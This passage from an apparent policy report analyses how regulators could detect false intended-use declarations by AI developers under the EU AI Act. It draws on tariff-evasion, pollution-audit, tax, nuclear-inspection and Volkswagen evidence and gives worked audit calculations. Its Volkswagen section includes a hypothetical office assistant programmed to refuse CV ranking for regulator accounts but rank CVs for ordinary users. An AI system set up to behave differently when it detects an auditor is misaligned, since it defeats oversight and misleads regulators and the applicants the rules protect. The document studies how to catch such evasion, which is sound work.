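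Furniture provides the clearest example. In 1996, the highest and lowest taxes within narrow groups of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% larger for the most heavily taxed items. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the gap was only about 3% larger for those items. Importers seem to have largely stopped mislabeling furniture once doing so no longer lowered their taxes.

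Evasion barely responded to tax at low rates but rose noticeably once the rate passed 34%. The formula predicts such a threshold if the expected penalty is roughly fixed, because lying starts to pay only when the saving exceeds that penalty. But Fisman and Wei couldn't confirm that penalties were fixed. Chinese law was vague about fines, and in some cases the state executed importers and customs officials.

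If the fine is a multiple of the amount saved, G, then G cancels out of the inequality. Larger savings then give a company no extra reason to lie, and at a 3.5% chance of detection, any fine above about 29 times the saving deters everyone. The AI Act ties its maximum fines to turnover instead, so a company with more to save has more reason to under-declare.

Later work mostly supports the pattern, although the size of the effect varies a lot. Bressan and Mattos (2023) found that a one-point cut in the tax on a similar product raised evasion in Brazil by 0.54% by value, a much weaker response than in China. *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance* (Bibler, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the tariffs that other countries imposed on American goods in the 2018 trade war. It estimates that compliance fell from about 78% to 53% as tariffs rose, and that it is nearly complete when tariffs are close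 to zero. The paper counts legal avoidance, such as routing goods through duty-free zones, as non-compliance, so not all of the remaining 47% is fraud.

Bibler and colleagues also found nearly full compliance for standardised goods, whose market price customs officers can look up, and much less for goods that vary in quality and design. Developers' declarations of intended use are more like those for the second group, because officials have little to compare them with.

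Importers also switch methods when officials block one way of evading tariffs. Javorcik and Narciso, in *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, studied 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization between 1996 and 2008 and had to stop letting customs officers value goods at their own discretion. Before a country joined, prices were under-reported more on goods with higher tariffs, probably with the help of bribed officers. Afterwards that link disappeared, though in Ecuador, which had negotiated a five-year delay, it disappeared only when the delay ended. But importers began misreporting quantities and product types instead, and overall evasion stayed the same. If the EU stops providers from hiding behind general descriptions, some may likewise switch to claiming the exemption for preparatory tasks.

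Teti (2024) shows that the World Bank tariff database used in much of this research contains errors that can bias results in either direction. Gaps between two countries' records can also arise from shipping costs and honest confusion, particularly in Hong Kong, where most exports to China had come from somewhere else.

Anne, Chalendard and colleagues (*Containing Tariff Evasion*, 2023) avoided some of these problems by matching individual shipping containers in French export records with the same containers in Madagascar's import records. The lists of products differed for half of the containers, but only 19% involved a switch to goods with lower tariffs. Most switches made no difference to the rate. The formula assumes that companies minimise their costs, but more than two-fifths of containers had discrepancies that increased the duty the importer owed.

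Yet Madagascar would have collected 24% more in tariffs if importers had reported what the French exporters did, and misclassification accounted for about a third of the loss. Five importers caused three-quarters of it, and they were not among the biggest. So the model describes a few companies well, and those companies cause most of the loss. If AI developers behave similarly, a survey of wrong declarations would find mostly confusion, but a regulator who concluded that dishonesty was unimportant would be badly wrong.

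### Choosing the convenient reading

A company often doesn't know which category is correct, but the formula assumes that it does and is deciding whether to lie. If a lawyer can defend two readings of a rule, an honest company has good reason to adopt the cheaper one, and its managers may never feel they did anything wrong.

Vague rules also make it harder to deter dishonest companies. Auditors who can't be sure a declaration is false will let more false ones pass. If vagueness cuts the probability of detection from 70% to 30%, the penalty needed in the first example rises from €857,000 to €2 million. In practice the penalty is likely to fall, because courts are reluctant to punish a reasonable mistake.

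In 2021, the Commission considered a law with only general criteria, under which each provider would assess its own system's risk. It rejected this because companies would face too much legal uncertainty, and proposed a list of uses instead. Lawmakers later added exemptions that depend on whether a system materially influences decisions, which brought back much of the judgement the list was meant to remove. In its 2025 document, the Commission acknowledged that uncertainty over the high-risk classification was causing difficulties for companies.

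### Reasons not to look

A rule based on intent can reward a company for not knowing what its customers do. Suppose the maker of the office assistant suspects that a third of requests involve CVs, and could check by having its software sort a month of requests by topic. An authority may later use the result to argue that the company knew it was selling recruitment software, whereas without the analysis its managers can truthfully say they didn't know. A cautious lawyer might advise against the analysis, even though it would help the company improve the product.

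The AI Act makes this worse because it requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale. A company that declares a low-risk use does not have to collect the evidence that could prove the declaration wrong.

Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether the design infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as if it had known about the patent. But the court's test is demanding, because a company must both believe that the fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that merely never builds a tool for analysing its traffic would probably not meet that test.

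Providers can also have good reasons not to check how customers use their products. Business customers often pay for a promise that the supplier won't read their documents, so a law that treated every unread log as suspicious would punish companies for protecting privacy. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines avoids this problem for products that a provider presents as suitable for everything, because its test is which uses were foreseeable, not what the provider knew.

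### Passing the duties to the customer

A truthful disclaimer can save a provider the cost of compliance, because a customer who ignores it may take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper describes a broader argument that the user of a general-purpose system always sets its intended purpose, because only the user decides what to do with it. The draft guidelines reject this argument for providers that don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, so providers have a strong reason to write exclusions.

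In January 2025, before the draft appeared, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already forbidding high-risk uses in their licence terms. The article attributes this to their appetite for risk under an unclear law. It doesn't name the providers or say how many there were, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. DLA Piper observes that many such providers advertise to human resources departments, so some exclusions may conflict with the providers' own marketing.

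A company can exclude a use in good faith. If it hasn't tested its assistant on job applicants, for example, it ought to tell customers not to use it on them. The exclusion is more credible if the company also blocks obvious attempts to rank CVs, because it gives up some revenue by doing so. A company that does nothing to enforce the exclusion keeps collecting subscription fees from recruiters, while the recruiters carry the legal risk.

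Customers may not realise that the disclaimer leaves them liable. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in the article, called the rules a "massive time bomb", because one employee who screens CVs with a forbidden tool might turn the whole company into the provider of a high-risk system. Management might learn of this only when a rejected applicant asks how the company made the decision. In the formula, the disclaimer moves the expected penalty to the customer, but the penalty can't deter customers who don't know about it.

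The article also raises the case of a provider that bans CV screening for everyone except a few high-value clients. Lawyers could argue that these clients have a separate product with its own intended purpose, and that only this product is high-risk. The provider would then do the compliance work only for customers who pay enough to cover it, and everyone else would use the same model under a disclaimer.

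### Why a company might declare too much

A company that is unsure which category is correct can also have reason to choose the stricter one. It has to weigh the certain cost of compliance against a penalty that applies only if its system is high-risk. If q is the probability that the system is high-risk, declaring the stricter category is cheaper when q × a × d × F exceeds G.

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. With the earlier audit figures and a compliance cost of €30,000, it makes financial sense for the company to declare its product high-risk if it sees even a 1.5% chance that the category applies. A company with a turnover of €10 million faces a maximum fine of €300,000 and an expected penalty of only €10,500, so it saves money by under-declaring even when it is certain the category applies. The same law can therefore push large companies into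 needless paperwork while failing to deter small ones. Real fines are usually below the maximum, and lenient treatment of honest mistakes weakens the pressure on both large and small companies.

Buyers can provide a stronger incentive than fines. An employer that wants to screen applicants lawfully has good reason to prefer a product whose maker has declared that use and done the compliance work that the employer might otherwise have to do. The Commission predicted in 2021 that business customers would value this reassurance, and that small, little-known suppliers would gain more from it than established brands. It was promoting its own proposal at the time, but a lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters said that the most advanced corporate buyers already study providers' usage policies when they negotiate licences. This incentive works only with buyers who know that they need a high-risk product,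 not with a manager who just wants a quick ranking of applicants.

False statements can also be expensive for reasons outside AI law. A customer or investor who relied on one may sue, and a customer may also cancel the contract. Employees know what the sales team says and may report it. Whistleblowers' reports have cost drug companies a lot of money.

### A laboratory, a start-up and an anonymous publisher

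The same formula gives quite different answers for different developers. With a saving of €30,000, the chance of being caught that would deter a company depends on its turnover:

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine for neglecting a high-risk provider's duties | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | €15,000 | No chance is high enough |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 10% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 |

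A large laboratory has little reason to lie about a single specialised product. It can easily afford to comply, journalists and competitors watch what it sells, and a proven lie would damage its dealings with governments and large customers. It has more to gain from keeping its general assistant out of the high-risk category. Otherwise, it would have to meet the requirements for every listed use it had failed to exclude, for a product that changes every few months. Avoiding this could save it many times €30,000, and a carefully worded exclusion may be enough, without any false statement. Regulators should probably worry less about laboratories lying than about laboratories that don't enforce their exclusions or commission analyses of customer traffic.

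A start-up has the strongest financial reason to under-declare. If its turnover is below €1 million, the maximum fine is smaller than the €30,000 saving, so it would save money by under-declaring even if it knew that an authority would catch it. But the authority can also order the product off the market, and a start-up with only one product might not survive that. A start-up that sells to the recruitment departments of large companies also has to satisfy their lawyers, who will ask for proof of compliance before they sign, whereas customers who buy €20 subscriptions online probably won't ask.

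The formula predicts little about what someone will declare when they publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under a pseudonym. An authority can't fine a publisher it can't find, so the expected penalty is practically zero. The publisher may also gain almost nothing from a false declaration, because they have no sales to protect and wouldn't pay for compliance anyway. Some pseudonymous publishers do care about their standing among other developers and describe their models carefully. Others write "for research only" because everyone else does. A reader can't tell which kind of publisher wrote a notice. The pressure to state the use correctly falls on whichever company later builds a product on the model and sells it under its own name.

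## Which audit designs catch false declarations?

An authority can make under-declaring riskier by paying for more audits, but the design of the audits can matter just as much. Tax agencies, pollution regulators and nuclear inspectors have tried several designs, and researchers have tested some of them in large experiments.

### Drawing lots or following suspicions

Suppose 1,000 document tools are on the market, 50 of them have false declarations, and auditors recognise 70% of the false declarations they examine. An authority that audits 100 tools at random will examine about five false declarations and recognise three or four. It can catch more by following complaints, odd advertising and tips from employees, who exposed most of the big drug-marketing schemes. If it chooses 100 tools this way and 30 of them have false declarations, its auditors will recognise about 21.

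The targeted audits catch six times as many false declarations but, like the British export inspections, they are a poor guide to the whole market. An estimate based on them would put the error rate at 21%, when the true rate is 5%.

Random audits can measure the rate of false declarations and test whether the authority suspects the right companies. If most of the false declarations they find come from companies that nobody suspected, the authority needs better criteria for targeting. Random audits also have some chance of catching a company that lies carefully. But about 95 of every 100 random audits fall on honest companies, which is hard to justify if targeted audits are short of staff.

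The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses both methods. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) describes a programme that screens certain individual tax returns for signs of fraud. The IRS credits it with stopping $88 billion in invalid refunds between 2018 and 2024. To estimate how much tax people fail to report, the agency draws on a statistical sample of audits, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Johnson, who used to run the agency's statistics.

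### How many audits are enough?

If p is the share of declarations that are false and d is the detection probability, a single random audit has a p × d chance of exposing a false declaration. The chance that n audits expose none is (1 − pd)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of exposing at least one, this has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd)

With 5% of declarations false and 70% detection, pd is 0.035 and the authority needs 85 audits. The number rises quickly if false declarations are rarer or auditors are worse at recognising them:

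| Share of declarations that are false | Audits needed at 100% detection | At 70% detection | At 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 1,497 |

If an authority completes 85 audits and finds no false declarations, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of declarations are false, but only if its auditors recognise 70% of the false ones. If they recognise 20%, the true rate could be as high as 17%. Low detection is a realistic worry, because New York City's officials found one problem in files where the state's auditors found at least 17.

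Measuring the rate takes many more audits than finding one case. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the authority needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

To estimate a 5% rate of false declarations within a margin of 2 percentage points, the authority would need 457 audits, even with perfect detection. With 70% detection, the auditors would see a rate of about 3.5% and have to divide it by 0.7 to estimate the true rate. The division also magnifies the sampling error, so the authority would need about 662 audits for the same margin.

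The number of audits needed grows much more slowly than the market. In the 457-audit case, an authority overseeing 1,000 products needs 314 audits, and one overseeing 10,000 needs about 437. If the authority wants a separate figure for each of the eight areas on the AI Act's high-risk list, it would need more than 3,600 audits, at 457 per area.

These calculations treat the detection probability as known, but the authority has to estimate it. It could hide declarations it knows to be false among the files and count how many the auditors flag, or have a second team repeat some of the audits. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) instead uses a statistical technique called detection controlled estimation to add unreported income that the auditors probably missed.

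### Auditors who work for the company they audit

An auditor may also recognise a false declaration and choose not to report it. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

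But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system for two years:

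- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

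Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges' staff to some of the plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting anyone to check. The results for particulate matter (fine dust and soot) were striking:

| Readings at plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Only just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

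The auditors seem to have made up readings that were good enough to pass but not so good that they would attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 80%, to roughly 5%.

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for regulators, because they can change how auditors are paid more easily than they can judge auditors' character.

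The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% drop. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from a truthful report. Better audits would probably have less effect where the authority rarely acts on the results.

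Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. At plants under the old system, auditors' readings were also more accurate if another of their firm's clients had recently been checked. But each part could fail without the others. An auditor with a generous flat fee might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and surprise checks would be less effective if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditors.

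In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Some had closed or considered themselves exempt, while others risked a penalty.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence who audits whom. Under New York City's hiring law, employers still choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, which is the weakness that Gujarat removed.

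### Asking somebody else

The checks in Gujarat worked because pollution is physical and a second team could measure it. Income may not be measurable in this way, but the employer or bank that paid it usually has a record.

Denmark's tax authority receives such records for most income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to study how people respond to audits. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

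The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party also reported, but on 37% of the income that only they reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these figures imply that people concealed about 2% of the total. NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

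American figures show the same pattern. The IRS estimates the share of income that people misreport, after subtracting overstatements from understatements:

| Type of income | What the IRS receives from others | Share misreported, 2014–2016 | Projected tax underreported, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer reports the amount and withholds tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar | The payer reports the amount | 6% | $22 billion |
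| Sole traders' profits, rents, farm income and similar | Little or nothing | 55% | $179 billion |

The rates are old, and the 2022 amounts assume that people still behave as they did in 2014–2016, but these are the latest figures available. Johnson notes that the update due in autumn 2025 was delayed, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported in November 2026 that it still hadn't appeared.

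Third-party reporting does not explain the whole difference between 1% and 55%. A plumber who works alone has to keep accounts and decide which expenses count, so will make more honest mistakes than an employee who copies a figure from a form. Neither country randomly chose whose income third parties would report. The Danish researchers randomised the audits and letters, so their results are good evidence of how people respond to the threat of an audit, but not of what would happen if a third party started reporting a plumber's income. Still, the gap is so large in both countries that different rates of honest error seem unlikely to explain most of it.

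Third-party records work best when the third party has no reason to support a false declaration. An employer, for example, has little to gain from hiding wages, because it normally deducts them from its taxable profits. But a software company and a customer that uses its office assistant to rank job applicants both save money if the product stays out of the high-risk category, so an auditor should give little weight to agreement between their descriptions.

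Records also fail when people avoid creating them, for example by paying cash. GAO included this hidden economy when it estimated that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. The IRS has audited returns for decades and can estimate how much tax goes unpaid, but the high estimate of how much people conceal on purpose is still more than twice the low one.

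Kleven and colleagues also found that people in the Danish experiment reported more of their own income after receiving a letter, and that the effect grew with the audit probability it stated. So an authority can increase reporting by telling people how likely an audit is, as long as it doesn't tell them when to expect one.

### Inspecting someone who plans around the inspector

A government that wants to divert nuclear material can study the inspectors' habits and move the material when they are unlikely to notice. Mathematicians have analysed this problem since the 1960s as a game between an inspector and the party they inspect. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, if that fails, detecting them quickly and with the highest possible probability.

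An inspector and a company each do best by being unpredictable. If the company knows that the inspector comes every March, it will break the rules in April. If the inspector learns this and comes in April, the company will switch to March.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates the best odds for an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, against an opponent who can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in four quarters, the company wants to break the rules once, and the penalty is as large as the gain. The inspector should come in the first quarter with a probability of one in five. If that visit is still unused, the probability rises to one in four for the second quarter and one in three for the third, and the inspector comes in the last quarter if there has been no visit by then. Seen from January, the odds for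 the four quarters are 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%.

Even with these odds, the company can expect to keep 60% of the gain, because after the inspection it can break the rules safely for the rest of the year. Larger fines reduce this share but never eliminate it. If the penalty is b times the gain, the company can still expect to keep 3/(b + 4) of the gain.

An inspector can close this loophole by deciding at random each quarter whether to visit, with a 25% chance regardless of earlier visits. This still averages one visit a year, though some years will have none and others several. Breaking the rules then has a 75% chance of success in every quarter, and a penalty of more than three times the gain is enough to deter it. For the same reason, an AI company that has just passed an audit should be as likely as any other to face one next month.

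It also helps if the inspector publicly commits to the odds of an inspection. Otherwise, an inspector who expects everyone to behave will be tempted to skip visits, and companies that foresee this will sometimes cheat. *Decision Procedures for Safeguards Systems*, an article on nuclear inspections, concludes that the inspected party will certainly act legally if the authority announces its procedure, but that some illegal behaviour remains if it doesn't. This result comes from an idealised model in which the penalty is large enough and everyone believes the announcement. An agency like the US export bureau, which lost track of checks it had already approved, would have trouble convincing anyone that it would follow its announced procedure.

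### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies some of this reasoning when it checks countries' declarations of their nuclear material. It can't measure everything, so it takes samples large enough to give a required probability of detecting the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

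Suppose a country declares 200 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. It could divert 8 kilograms by emptying four of them. Inspectors who open about 105 containers at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one. But the country could instead take 40 grams from every container. Each container the inspectors opened would then be short by only 2%, which a quick measurement could easily miss.

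Inspectors therefore need many quick measurements to catch large losses from a few containers, and a few precise ones to catch small losses from many. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it as false. An ordinary sample-size formula treats the probability of identification as fixed, but a declarer who knows the inspectors' methods can lower it. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which someone is trying to avoid detection.

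The agency also checks whether a country's declarations are consistent with one another. For each facility, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left. If a plant started with 100 kilograms, received 40, shipped 35 and now has 102, then 3 kilograms are missing. Measurement error might explain the difference. To hide a theft, an operator has to falsify several figures so that they still add up. Some of those figures can also be checked against the sender's or recipient's records, much as China's import records could be compared with Hong Kong's export records.

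In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. It gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency access to the plutonium and to some of the waste, which should have matched. Laboratory analysis showed that they didn't match and that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Cross-checking therefore exposed the false declaration, even though inspectors never saw the missing plutonium. But when the agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected more waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty that required inspections. Inspectors couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

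A more basic weakness of inspections is that they can miss what a country doesn't declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in place, while a secret weapons programme continued in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Iraq's declaration left out the important facts, as Syria's did later. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places, but each country has to accept it separately.

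### Volkswagen and the test the car could recognise

Larger samples don't help if a product behaves differently whenever somebody tests it. American regulators used to check diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, where the cars ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the emissions controls fully working during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

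The laboratory readings were accurate, so an honest auditor could have repeated the tests on every car Volkswagen sold without noticing anything wrong. The detection probability in the sample-size formula was close to zero, and no number of these audits would have been enough.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the tests. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted about 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. The council expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean, and hoped to show European regulators what was possible rather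 than to catch a cheat.

After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

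Although the regulators could keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market, they still needed more than a year to get an answer. An authority that could only ask questions would probably have waited longer. The case also depended on outsiders who could get ordinary cars and drive them wherever they liked. Volkswagen didn't choose the cars and couldn't tell that anyone was measuring their emissions.

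A milder version of the problem arises whenever the declarer knows a test is coming. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its boilers more gently on the day of the visit. British exporters did better on revisits, perhaps partly because they too knew a test was coming.

Software makes it easier for a company to hide what a product does from regulators. The maker of an office assistant could program it to refuse to rank CVs for any account registered to a regulator but rank them for everyone else. An auditor who wants to know what customers get would have to buy a subscription under an ordinary name, upload realistic CVs and save the results, since the company could change the product the next day.

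## How could AI declarations be checked, and what could replace them?

An auditor can compare a declaration of intended use with the developer's other documents, the product's behaviour, records of what customers do, and reports from applicants and employees. Each kind of evidence misses something, and some of it becomes unavailable if the developer publishes its model's weights. Few auditors have a mandate to look at intended use, because most of the recent audit schemes for AI concern safety procedures. Some rules are based on a model's abilities, its training or the size of its developer instead of its intended use, but most of these rules still rely on what developers report.

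### Comparing the documents

The easiest check is to read everything the developer has written about the product. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists what an auditor should look for in the technical documentation and instructions, including the declared purpose, the conditions of use, the intended users, any explicit exclusions, and assumptions such as a human checking the output. The auditor can then check whether the sales material matches. If the manual for a CV formatter says the tool doesn't assess applicants, but a sales slide promises "your best candidates first", the company will find the contradiction hard to explain because it wrote both.

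Data protection contracts can also help check a developer's declaration. When a software company processes personal data for a customer, EU law requires a contract that states the purpose of the processing, the type of data and the categories of people concerned. If the contract lists job applicants, the company would struggle to claim that it never expected to process CVs. But many companies use a standard form that lists every category that might apply, so an individually negotiated contract is better evidence.

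Comparing a company's documents for consistency can miss a false declaration, because a careful company can make them all agree while telling customers something different on the phone. It can also cast doubt on an honest start-up, whose website may contradict the manual because the person who wrote it never read the manual. The check also works badly for software that a company builds for its own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that internal use is then arguably the intended purpose, but there would be no brochure or customer contract to compare with the documentation.

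### Trying the excluded use

An auditor can also open an ordinary account, upload fifty invented CVs and ask for a ranking. If the office assistant produces one, the company isn't enforcing its exclusion of recruitment. That doesn't prove that any customer uses the assistant this way, or that the company wants them to.

A single refusal is weak evidence that an assistant won't rank job applicants, because it might refuse "rank these applicants" but answer "which of these people has the most relevant experience?" Suppose an auditor tries 60 wordings, chosen at random from those that recruiters might use, and the assistant refuses them all. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the assistant would answer no more than about 5% of such wordings. But if it does answer 5%, and each attempt is independent, a recruiter who tries ten wordings has about a 40% chance of getting a ranking.

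The test should include requests that the assistant ought to accept, such as an applicant asking for help with their own CV. Otherwise a developer could pass by blocking every document that mentions a job, and then loosen the filter when customers complain.

An auditor can learn more from tests when a company has claimed an exemption, because the claim is about what the tool does. For the CV formatter, the auditor could write 50 CVs that each explain a career break and check whether each summary includes the explanation. If 20 summaries omit it, the company will struggle to argue that its summaries don't influence who gets an interview.

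### Summarising the traffic

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can find out how often customers use it for recruitment without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic described a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model gives each group a title. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts, and staff see only the titles and sizes of the rest.

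Summaries like these show actual use, which neither documents nor tests can do, but they have several weaknesses:

- Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it can also hide a use that only one or two recruitment agencies have discovered.
- A small share of conversations can affect many people. If 0.1% of a million conversations rank applicants, and each contains 200 CVs, the assistant has ranked 200,000 applications.
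- Rare uses are hard to count. If the software finds 90% of those 1,000 conversations but also mislabels 1% of the others, fewer than one in ten of the conversations it labels as recruitment will be about recruitment.
- The developer runs the software and reports the result.

An auditor can partly fix the last two problems by sending invented recruitment conversations through ordinary accounts. If the auditor sends 500 and the developer's summary includes 350 of them, the software is finding about 70%. The auditor would also need to read a sample of the conversations labelled as recruitment, with customers' permission, to see how many labels are wrong. Neither check works for business customers who pay for a service that keeps no logs.

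### What customers, applicants and employees know

Customers' records are the best evidence of how much weight people give to an AI system's output. For a tool that ranks job applicants, an auditor could take 20 vacancies and compare the tool's top ten for each with the ten people the employer interviewed. A close match would suggest that the employer chose interviewees by the ranking, though a recruiter might have picked the same people without it.

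The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer that thinks it is using an ordinary office tool has no such duty and might keep no logs.

A complaint can lead an auditor to a particular employer, but rejected applicants seldom know which software the employer used or how its maker described it. Someone rejected at two in the morning, minutes after applying, has some reason to suspect that no person read the application, but still couldn't identify the product for the authority.

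Employees are the best source on intent, since they hear what managers want and what the sales team promises. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements, but unlike the American False Claims Act, it doesn't offer them a share of any fine. The protections in Illinois's new AI law are narrower. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A salesperson who pitches an AI office assistant to recruiters probably isn't one of them. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, mentions a second protection for anyone who reports a violation of the law in good faith, but it would help the salesperson only if the pitch violated that law.

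### When the weights are public or the user hides

The evidence that remains depends on who controls the model and who is hiding something:

| Evidence | If the developer publishes the weights | If the deployer hides its use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of documents | Still available for the original model | Still available, but reveals nothing about that deployer |
| Tests of the excluded use | Valid only for the version tested, since anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing | Still show what the product can do |
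| Summaries of traffic | Lost, unless a hosting company keeps logs | Still available, unless the deployer disguises its requests |
| Customers' records | Still available, if the auditor can find the customers | Mostly lost without an inspection |
| Complaints | Still possible, but rarely identify the model | Rare, because applicants don't know |
| Insiders | Mainly the deployer's staff | Often the only direct evidence |

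The hardest case for an auditor is an employer that downloads a model, runs it on its own computers and tells nobody. The developer has no logs and may never have heard of the employer. Unless an employee talks or an inspector visits, the authority is unlikely to find out. If the employer instead buys a product that another company built on the model, the authority can examine that company's documents, tests and logs, and would do better to start there than with the model's developer.

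### A programme for 1,000 exemptions

Suppose 1,000 providers have declared that their systems are on the EU's high-risk list but exempt, and 10% of these claims are false. The authority can't audit them all, so it first uses software to compare each database entry with the company's website and manual. The screen catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the justified ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
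|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Justified claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

If the authority fully audits all 105 flagged companies, it will find that 57% made false claims, compared with the 10% it would find through random audits. But the screen misses another 40 false claims, which auditing the flagged companies won't reveal.

It should therefore also audit a random 100 of the 895 companies that the screen passed. On average, four or five of the 100 will have false claims. If the auditors recognise every false claim they examine, there is more than a 99% chance that they will find at least one that the screen missed.

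A sample of 100 random audits is too small to measure how many false claims the screen misses. If the auditors find four false claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10% of the companies that passed, or about 10 to 89 companies. The screen could be catching anywhere from 40% to 86% of all false claims. To estimate the share of passing companies with false claims within 2 percentage points, the authority would need about 280 random audits.

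Even the smaller programme involves 205 full audits. If each takes a week, one auditor would need about four and a half years to complete them. A national authority could probably afford this if the exemptions were a priority.

The results depend heavily on how common false claims are. If only 2% are false, the same screen flags 61 companies, of which 12 made false claims. Officials who found that four out of five flags were wrong might conclude that the software had stopped working, when in fact the companies had become more honest.

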